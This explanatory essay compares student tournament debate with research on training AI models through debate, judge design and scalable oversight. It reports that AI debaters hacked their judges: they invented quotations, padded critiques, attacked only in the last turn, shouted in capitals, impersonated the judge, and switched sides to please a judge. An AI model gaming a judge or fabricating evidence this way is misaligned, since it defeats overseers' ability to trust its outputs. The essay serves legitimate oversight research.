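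That assumes the secretary always types the ninth letter first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it already, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain to be typed, there are k + 2 possibilities for the ninth, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer also wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge thought the logic was good, then ended with several unfinished sentences about being rewarded. The real judge called the reasoning sound and accepted 128.

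### What the critic changed

Adding a critic kept the judge's coefficient stable for much longer and slightly raised peak accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The judge-alone figures pool three runs and the debate figures pool four, while the last row comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

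With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, whereas with debate it stayed near its best. This difference is more important than the two extra points, because a developer working on a task without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked. A method that stays accurate is much safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

Some of this stability might come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so hacking could have taken longer to appear. But when they paired earlier and later versions of the debaters, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%. This suggests that training had stabilized rather than just delayed the hacking.

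The critic's best objections were correct. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression involving three positive numbers. It found a lower bound for their sum and based its answer on that bound. The critic pointed out, within its 100 words, that no three positive numbers could reach the bound, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another debate, the proposer correctly found that x was 64 or 1/4, but the critic claimed there was a contradiction in how the proposer had treated zero. The judge checked the objection and rejected it.

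The critic also complained that problems were ambiguous, such as about whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

The critic was originally instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it hardly ever did. A version instructed to attack learned the same behaviour. Similarly, the college debate association CEDA asked for slower, more thoughtful speeches, but judges kept voting for fast ones.

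The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but still reached about the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This was a mild test, since a model that had learned deception in earlier training might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

Competition did not always help. When the judge had to pick the better of two solutions to the same problem, roughly as on a debate ballot, the proposer hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

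### When critics could write as much as they liked

All the debate results above come from runs with a limit on critique length. In preliminary runs without limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues blame a bias in the judge towards longer answers. They give no figures for these runs, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed.

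The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess, though the critic could still reason for longer in private. Training became stable, but at 150 words the critic was more aggressive, used more bold type, and occasionally dominated. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in which the critic, writing in capital letters, demanded that the judge rule against a solution because of its catastrophic, "irrefutable flaw".

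This considerably qualifies the main result. Kenton and colleagues themselves think that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. The restriction can also prevent a critic from showing the judge a real error it has found, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

A further experiment suggests that space is not the only obstacle. The researchers trained critics on the true answers, rewarding some for saying whether a solution was correct and others for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The first group learned its task fairly well, while the second improved only slowly. A critic could apparently identify the correct answer and still struggle to persuade the judge of it, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too erratic to learn from.

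Judge quality mattered too. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to under 50 words. The critic mainly bluffed against this judge, either making up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge readily accepted these claims.

Letting the proposer reply to the critique brought the judge back to discussing mathematical details and raised the proposer's accuracy nearly to the level debate had achieved with the stronger judge. But the proposer, too, resorted to capital letters and accusations in its replies. With the stronger judge, allowing a reply had not helped.

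### Harsh objections and late attacks

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found more persistent judge hacking. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open-weight model, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta. The debaters argued about the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The longest debates had four turns: a proposal, a critique, a reply and a final response from the critic.

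The critic learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emotive language, usually calling it incomplete or less than a proper proof. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to say at first that the proposal looked correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The same thing happened more slowly with a judge as capable as the debaters.

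Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. This could happen because the training program compared eight attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose four of the eight are correct, and the judge has become so harsh that correct answers earn an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.05. The overall average is 0.125, so correct answers still score above it and wrong ones below, and the proposer still learns to be correct. A fairer judge that gave 0.90 and 0.30 would provide a signal four times as strong in the same direction.

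If the critic won every round, all eight attempts would score zero and the proposer would learn nothing. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits, where the critic almost always won, but did not collapse here.

The team reported only one run of each set-up and had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The debaters had also largely mastered the problems before training began. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team had to limit their reasoning to 768 tokens, or under 600 words, so part of the gain in accuracy may have been recovery from that limit. The critic's tactics are better established than the benefit to the proposer, because the same pattern appeared with both judges and anyone can read the transcripts.

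Some attempts at debate training produced no learned tactics. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on reading-comprehension questions, using a more elaborate form of debate in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. They say that the debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimates, but they also found that the arguing model hardly changed during training. This is better evidence that small models are hard to train than that debate encourages cheating.

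### Picking the best of 20

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated them by having a model write several answers and keeping the one that the judge scored highest. This produces roughly the kind of answer that training would encourage, without changing the model. Keeping the best of 20 answers selects more strongly for high scores than keeping the best of five.

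The debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, and the main judge was a weaker open-weight Qwen model. The 28 questions included programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, the debater wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, which came to more than 50,000 pieces of text and cost about $500.

On the programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen programs more convincing but less accurate when the judge saw no critique. When the judge saw one, stronger selection made them more accurate. On the visual puzzles, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Adding a reply to the critique helped on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

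Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, likewise found that the hacking seen when models train against an AI judge also appears under this kind of selection, in both code and competition mathematics. So a model doesn't need to learn anything new to fool a judge, because some of its ordinary answers are already misleading and selection can pick those out.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows that a good verdict may depend only loosely on a good argument. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. On the smallest network with two branches, which has a centre and two tips, the program's formula gives six. One critic also worked out six, decided that the formula happened to match, and said that it must fail somewhere else. The judge still thought the program was probably right. A second critic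 said that the correct figure was four, and the judge became certain that the program was wrong.

The program was wrong, but both critics had also miscalculated. The correct figure is five, because the walk takes one step to a tip, one step back to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other tip. The judge believed the critic whose mistake supported a confident conclusion.

Arcadia Alignment also selected the most damaging critiques, to imitate a critic that had been trained too. This made almost no difference to accuracy, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that debate with an untrained critic worked no better than having no critic. The results might differ because of how strongly the proposer was optimized. As Arcadia Alignment suggests, a proposer that has trained for a long time may find arguments that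 an ordinary critic can't handle, while picking the best of 20 answers may not be enough to produce them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training and found that it helped on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and later replies neither helped nor hurt. Student debates seem to work differently, since older studies found that winners stood out most in refutation.

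### Which tournament tactics appeared?

The table sets each behaviour beside its nearest equivalent in student debate.

| AI behaviour | Nearest tournament tactic | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Critic writes longer and longer critiques | Spreading | Partly |
| Critic calls correct answers incomplete or fatally flawed | Lists of trivial objections | Close |
| Critic agrees at first, then attacks in the last turn | Holding an argument back until it is hard to answer | Close |
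| Critic invents quotations from the proposer | Fabricated or distorted evidence | Close |
| Critic complains about the wording of the problem | Topicality and disputes over definitions | Loose |
| Debaters use capitals, bold type and accusations | Forceful delivery before a lay judge | Loose |
| Proposer writes comments in the judge's or critic's name | None | |

Spreading is only a partial match because it works mainly by overloading opponents. In the DeepMind runs without word limits, the proposer had no chance to reply to the critique, so the extra words must have influenced the judge directly. A better comparison might be a judge who is impressed by the amount of evidence without reading it.

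Invented quotations were riskier for the critic than they usually are for a student, because the AI judge had the proposer's whole solution and could have checked the quotations against it, while a debate judge rarely has the original magazine. The AI judge was still fooled when the researchers gave it very little room to reason, much as a human judge with an overdue ballot may not check a card. Unlike a student, however, the critic faced no special penalty for fabrication.

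A student debater could not impersonate the judge as the proposer did, because a human judge knows which words are his or her own. Many debaters tell the judge how the decision ought to read, but they do so openly, as advocates. A language model acting as judge receives the whole debate as a single text, so it is easier to confuse about who wrote what.

Some of the most important tournament tactics are missing from the AI experiments. Nobody reported a critic exaggerating a small risk by claiming it would lead to nuclear war, and mathematics problems leave little room for that tactic because their answers are either right or wrong. The debaters also couldn't choose their judges, because the researchers chose them.

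Winning through dropped arguments is missing too. In the two-turn DeepMind debates, the proposer never got to answer the critique. A judge that put tech over truth would have had to accept every objection, so the critic could have won every round by asserting that the answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues instead told the judge to decide whether the original answer was correct and to examine the critique sceptically. This is much closer to what Piotrowski wants from human judges, but it worked only as well as the judge's own mathematical ability allowed.

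Adapting to the judge probably goes further in AI training than in any tournament. A student meets many judges in a season, so an argument that only one of them likes has limited value, but the AI debaters faced the same judge in every round. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model's mathematical skill on new problems declined sharply, while its skill at pleasing the judge declined less. They suggest that a judge's mistakes may be similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

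## Why might truth help an AI debater more than a student debater?

AI debate can work only if defending the truth gives a debater some advantage. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) claimed in *AI safety via debate* that it does, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model trained to win should move towards honest answers, since every false one gives its opponent something to expose. They did not prove this for human judges, and wrote that only experiments could show whether it holds in a particular setting.

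### One path through the tree

In the main example in "AI Safety via Debate", someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

All the possible objections, the answers to them and the answers to those answers form a tree, and the full case for Bali depends on the whole tree. No judge could read that much, but a debate follows only one path through it, and each debater picks the branch that most damages the opponent's case. If a strong opponent could have raised any objection to Bali and chose the passport, the other objections were probably weaker. So if the passport objection fails, the judge has some reason to prefer Bali without hearing the other arguments.

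In some mathematical cases this reasoning is exact. Suppose a debater states how many primes are below one million, and the judge can't count them. The debater must also state how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater must then split that half the same way. After at most 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A debater who gave the right total can answer truthfully every time and will win.

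Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes an enormous amount of time. With only one debater, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. But real training may not produce perfect debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing stronger systems should therefore focus on learning.

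Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The two programs then chose the pixels. When the dishonest program had to name a false digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. When the dishonest program could wait and win with any wrong digit, the honest one won 74.4% of the time. A student team has a similar freedom when it offers several contradictory counterplans and keeps whichever one survives.

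### What tournaments lack

A lie is easiest to refute when the debaters can narrow their dispute to something the judge can check. They can rarely do this with national health insurance, which is partly a question of values. Even a chain of factual claims, like the one from a lost trade bill to nuclear war, depends on questions such as how Russia's government would react, which nobody in the room can look up.

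Students also can't choose their side, whereas each model in the 2018 proposal chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. So a model that starts with a wrong answer can win more often by switching to the right one, as Google DeepMind's proposer did after researchers told it to give wrong answers.

Irving and colleagues would also have the judge reward whichever debater gave the most true and useful information, while a tournament judge decides who debated better. They would let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. This would remove much of the reward for spreading, because a team that made ten arguments would give its opponents ten chances to find a fatal mistake.

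That rule would disadvantage an honest case built from several pieces of weak evidence, since an opponent could always attack the weakest piece. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

### Competitive debaters under other rules

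*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested what competitive debaters do when the judge is trying to find a correct answer. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and three members of the research team also had at least a year of competitive experience. The participants took turns as debaters and judges.

Each debate was about a science fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. One debater had to defend the right answer to a question about the story, and the other a tempting wrong one. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and chose whether to continue. Judges earned more points for putting a high probability on the right answer, lost a few for each extra round, and saw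 the right answer at the end.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates. In 96 other sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time, and accuracy was 74%. Advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. The true difference in accuracy between debates and adviser sessions could fairly easily be smaller or larger than 10 percentage points. The researchers also added the adviser sessions partway through the project, so the two groups were not perfectly matched.

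Still, debaters with tournament experience helped the judge find the truth when the judge wanted it and could trust the quotations. The researchers assigned the sides, so debaters choosing the side they believed can't explain this result. The experiment had no comparison group of novices, so it doesn't show whether tournament practice made the debaters more or less useful.

In 46% of the judges' two dozen or so mistakes in these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Only 8% involved a judge swayed by style or emotion. In at least one debate, the debater with the right answer lied, apparently thinking it would help.

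Michael and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as the debater. Judges were right 78% of the time with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with a single GPT-4 adviser, so debate gave no benefit. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than human debaters did and often repeated quotations.

### Does persuasive skill help the right side more?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on questions from the same collection of stories. They had a model write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges then chose the correct answer from two options.

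| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

They also compared 20 debaters of varying skill, made from four models. Each debater got two ratings on the scale used for chess players, one for arguing the right answer and one for arguing the wrong answer. The gap between the two predicts how often the right side wins when a debater faces a copy of itself.

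For example, suppose a debater is rated 1,200 when arguing the right side and 1,100 when arguing the wrong one. If it debates a copy of itself, the right side should win about 64% of the time. If practice adds 300 points to both ratings, the right side still wins about 64%, although the debater has become much more persuasive. If practice instead adds 300 points to the right side's rating and 200 to the wrong side's, the right side wins about 76%. Better technique makes verdicts less accurate only if it raises the wrong side's rating more than the right side's.

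Khan and colleagues found that as debaters became more persuasive, those defending the right answer gained a larger advantage and judges became more accurate. But when judges heard from only one adviser, advisers selected for persuasiveness improved most when defending wrong answers, and judges became less accurate.

Debaters in this experiment also had to work with reliable evidence. Software compared every quotation with the story, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives a further hint that solid evidence matters. Human judges who cited physical or concrete evidence to explain their decisions tended to be right more often, though the groups were small.

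Earlier training had also encouraged the models in Khan and colleagues' experiment to be honest, which may have made them unusually poor liars. The researchers selected persuasive arguments without training the models to produce them, so the models had no chance to learn new ways of deceiving a judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model from Meta to debate copies of itself about stories. Its reward was how confident a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo was in its answer, and the researchers never told it which answers were right. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points. Models trained to advise the judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

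After training, the AI debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. College finalists also came to read far more quotations over the years, but their judges could lose track of them. In the AI debates, each debater gave only two speeches, and the judge had no other way to learn what the story contained.

Refutation seems to have made little difference. In one comparison, two advisers wrote speeches for opposite answers without seeing each other's work, and a judge who read both was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for real debates. The judge was also just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and neither could reply. Either the models refuted each other badly or the judge ignored their refutations. These results support using two opposed debaters, but offer little support for the 2018 claim that the liar loses because the opponent exposes the lie.

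### Arguing for what one believes

A debater arguing for a wrong answer may believe it, so it isn't necessarily lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied belief separately from correctness by using questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's view stayed the same. The models then debated with a weaker model as judge.

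All four models won more often when they defended their own view. This is encouraging for AI debate if models' views are usually right. But the judge may often have agreed with those views from the start, which would make them easier to defend. It chose the same answer in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing.

The experiment also shows that debaters allowed to choose a side don't always choose the one they believe. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's view, the model often switched to the side the judge would like. Another model, comparing individual arguments without knowing who had written them, rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

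### Where AI training has the disadvantage

AI debaters get far more practice at finding a judge's weaknesses. The Kansas team that reached the 2025 college final had already debated 82 times that season. A student who kept up that pace through four years of high school and four of college would finish with about 650 debates. Arnesen and colleagues' small training run used about 5,000. The debater wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, so every debate had four possible endings and the judge gave about 20,000 verdicts in all. A student who loses can't go back and give a different second speech to see whether the verdict would change.

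More practice helps honest debaters too, so it doesn't by itself favour lying. It makes debaters better at whatever judges reward, including things judges reward by mistake.

A human judge can also learn from being fooled. Someone who has voted for the Facetors Guild argument once will probably hear about it from colleagues and refuse to vote for it again. A fixed AI judge can't learn this way. But tournament judges don't always learn the right lesson. Nobody tells them afterwards which claims were false, and over the decades many learned to tolerate speeches they could barely follow. Michael and colleagues recommend correcting an AI judge with new human judgements throughout training, which would help only if the people making those judgements can recognise the debaters' newest tricks.

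Tournament judges also tend to know more about debating than the students do, whereas an AI judge is usually weaker than the debaters.

The two AI debaters are often the same model. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because neither side can then win through greater ability. A model can also catch careless mistakes made by its copy. But if the model has learned a false claim about medicine, both copies will probably share the error and leave it unchallenged. A student's opponents come from another school and have done their own research, so they are more likely to recognize the error.

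Even different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Two copies of one model should share even more of their mistakes.

Irving and colleagues describe another danger of training a model against itself. Once both debaters are honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and may forget how. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. This is less likely in student debate, because new students arrive every year and someone is always trying a bad argument.

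### How much the tournament record should count

Student tournament results are weak evidence that AI debaters will learn to defeat the truth. Researchers didn't measure which side was right in student rounds, and each side's win rate doesn't show it. In experiments where researchers did measure it, using debates about stories with checked quotations, the right answer had an advantage that grew with the debaters' skill. Those experiments all used one collection of stories, but they are more direct evidence about AI debate than student ballots are.

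The record is stronger evidence that competitors will learn what judges reward, whatever the organisers ask for. This happened in several formats with different topics and rules, and AI critics instructed to be honest brokers did the same. The pattern doesn't depend on whether the question has a right answer or on who chose the sides.

For most other purposes, tournaments are a good source of hypotheses. One is that a debater who uses a long chain of doubtful steps will beat an opponent who can't find the weakest step in time. Michael and colleagues describe a very similar result from earlier experiments, in which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics problems. A dishonest debater could build an argument with so many pieces that neither side could point to the mistake, even though both knew the argument was wrong. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant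 problem in their own debates, where a quotation from the story could often settle the matter.

The tournament record should count for more when AI debaters argue about questions that no quotation can settle. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied debates closer to this kind. They concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden story to quote from, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not far above a coin toss. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

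Even these questions had known answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds plausible. An AI debate about whether to adopt national health insurance would share most of the difficulties of a student round on the topic.

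## Which tournament rules could help AI debate?

AI experiments most strongly support length limits and having software check quotations. Having the judge test claims instead of accepting them also helps, though some judges aren't capable enough to do so. Cross-examination looks promising, but there is less evidence for it. Lay judges are harder to recommend, because an AI judge usually already lacks the expertise the debate requires.

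### Limits on words

A word limit would remove the advantage of talking faster. If a five-minute rebuttal were limited to 750 words, debaters would have no reason to exceed 150 words a minute, although the negative would still have 13 minutes of speeches to the affirmative's five.

One college organisation has tried punishing speed instead of counting words. The National Forensic Association's *Lincoln-Douglas Debate* (2013), a set of rules for one-on-one policy debates, called rapid-fire delivery "antithetical" to the event. It encouraged judges to warn debaters who spoke too fast and, if they carried on, to vote against them even if they had won on the issues. The national tournament would remove any judge who encouraged speed and charge the judge's school for the rounds that judge no longer covered.

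Debaters seem to have kept spreading despite this. A proposal to change the speech times, the National Forensic Association's *Expand the time limits of the NFA LD Format* (2022), complained that debaters still wondered whether they could bury an opponent in arguments and then pick the one with the fewest answers. Its author wanted votes for a new format and may have exaggerated. But the National Forensic Association's *By-Laws* (2023) kept the warning and the loss while dropping the word "antithetical" and the threat to remove judges. They also encouraged judges to develop their own paradigms, and a judge who likes speed can choose never to give the warning.

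Software that counts words leaves no such discretion. When Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, the critic no longer won nearly every debate. They did not limit the proposer's original solution, so the rule was more like a cap on rebuttals than on whole cases.

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI, describes debates between people under a much tighter limit. Each debater had 250 characters, or about 40 words, for a claim and the two to four reasons supporting it. A fast policy debater could say that much in seven seconds. The judge had little to read, but debaters didn't have enough space to define their terms, and those defending wrong answers took advantage of this.

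### Cross-examination

In a tournament, an evasive opponent can use up much of a three-minute cross-examination.

Barnes and Christiano's team ran into similar evasions. In their debates, which used questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, one person honestly defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In early debates with few rules, even very smart judges who spent about an hour were unreliable.

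The team developed its rules in response to what the dishonest debaters did.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule meant to stop it |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a question, pretending not to understand it, or asking another one back | Each new round deals with one disputed claim from the round before, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
| Framing the problem so that individually true statements lead to a wrong answer | Both debaters present a case at the same time, then both attack the other's |
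| Changing what a phrase means when somebody challenges it | Debaters can question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate |

Policy debate influenced the symmetrical format. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had warned the team that attacking and defending might not be equally easy, as policy debaters already knew.

The team needed copies because of arguments like this one about an iceberg. A debater claimed that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the ice is taking up space that the air took up before, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could defend each step by switching to the meaning that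 made it true.

Under the new rule, the opponent asks an earlier copy of the debater which meaning it intended. The copy has no information about which step has since come under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to defend that step. If copies consistently give the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. If they give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes almost none of the judge's time.

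A developer can easily return an AI model to an earlier point in a conversation, but nobody can do this to a student. As a substitute, Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two in which one partner leaves the room and later answers the question after seeing only what the team had written by that earlier point. They had not yet tested this version. Policy debate already has teams of two, but both partners hear the whole round and can keep their answers consistent.

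The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. It also proved that, with perfect debaters, cross-examination lets a judge limited to quick calculations settle problems in NEXP, which include questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. Without cross-examination, the same judge can settle only problems in PSPACE. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often real judges would get the right answer.

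Letting the judge ask questions may help less. Elasky and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments with one AI model and found no significant effect on accuracy.

### No new arguments at the end

Tournaments forbid new arguments in rebuttals because the other side may have no chance to reply, though the "death drive" argument got around the rule. The National Forensic Association's version allows new evidence for an old argument, so judges have to decide what counts as a new argument.

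The AI critics that first praised an answer and then denounced it in the last turn would have broken this rule. A developer could enforce it by making the critic list all its objections in its first turn and deleting any new ones from later turns. The training experiments didn't try this, so it's unclear whether critics would respond by listing every objection they could think of.

Several teams, including Barnes and colleagues, have had both debaters write at the same time. Carro and colleagues chose this format because earlier research suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. Neither debater can read the other's closing speech before writing their own, but both can still introduce new material in their closing speeches.

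Developers could also drop the later speeches. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening assessment. For model pairs that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94–99% of problems. However, these models had not been trained to win, and a critic that had been might move its closing attack into the opening assessment.

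### Sources that everyone can check

Under the National Forensic Association's rules, debaters must let opponents and judges see copies of their evidence throughout the round, so opponents can catch a misquotation if they have time to look. In 2013, the rules required a debater whose case existed only on a laptop to let the opponent keep the laptop until the debate ended.

Software can instantly check a quotation against its source, as it did in the debates about science fiction stories, so the judge doesn't have to rely on an opponent to notice a mismatch. Barnes and colleagues used the same principle when they let debaters refer to earlier statements by number, and the judge could trust that each number stood for the exact words. A simple text comparison would also have exposed the quotations that Google DeepMind's critic invented when it faced a weakened judge.

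This is probably the easiest rule to adopt, since it adds no work for the judge and takes no space from honest debaters. It doesn't stop debaters from quoting accurately but out of context. The fragments about artillery and NATO at the Tournament of Champions would have passed, because the cards did contain those words.

### Checking claims before crediting them

Piotrowski's test asks only whether an argument is complete. An AI judge also has to work out whether it is right.

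Elasky and colleagues tested whether judges did so. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the comparison, the strong model argued for its solution without a critic. The researchers averaged judges' accuracy on right solutions with their accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

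Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five model pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. The table shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had verified the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Proposer alone | With a critic | Did the critic help? |
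|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 99% | 98% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 82% | 31% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | No |

The last two judges checked less when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as though it were a witness's testimony. A strict debate judge deliberately does something similar, recording that a claim went unanswered without asking whether it was true.

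Treating silence as agreement would have been especially risky here, because most of the critics' mistakes were failures to object to wrong solutions. A judge who took the critics' silence as a concession would have approved those solutions.

An update from June 2026 made the judges look less independent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairs tested on mathematics, two of which benefited from a critic. One of those two was the gpt-oss pair, which had not benefited on programming problems. But its judge did worse when the proposer defended the solution, and adding a critic only brought it back to the level it had reached when it saw the solution with no argument from either side.

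The update also reported that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's success rate fell from about 88% when the critic was right to 47% when it was wrong. The problems that fooled the critic were probably harder, which would explain part of the fall. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concluded that judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic much of the time, despite instructions to check. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, since they cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can write out its own working while still following the critic.

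Julian Michael, who led the earlier experiment with debates about stories, objected that a critic free to agree isn't really an opponent and that the set-up resembled a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial. A judge that copies its critic does well only if the critic is honest, so these gains could disappear once training rewards the critic for attacking everything.

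Barnes and colleagues used a rule closer to tech over truth. If a debater couldn't show a flaw in an argument, the judge was to assume that the argument was correct. This rule is easier to justify there than in a student round, because the judge could assume that one debater was completely honest, and that debater didn't have to fit an answer into a five-minute rebuttal.

The rule still failed when Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure the jets had to reach equally far if friction was ignored, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, suggested that one jet would go farther, and she couldn't find the mistake in it. Under the rule, the judge would have had to accept that argument.

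### Panels of judges

A panel can correct one judge's mistake if the others don't share it. Carro and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study of debates about little-known science. They collected 507 judgments from people and many more from AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, giving each side three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading each debate.

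| Who decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted votes | 52.5% | 55.3% |

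The three improvements for people with debates were statistically significant, and the changes for Claude were not. The researchers calculated the human group votes from judgments they had already collected, so the groups never met to vote.

Voting helped people only after the debate because it magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have, so the debate must first make them more likely to be right than wrong. If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right about 61% of the time. But if each is right only 41.3% of the time, the majority is right about 37% of the time.

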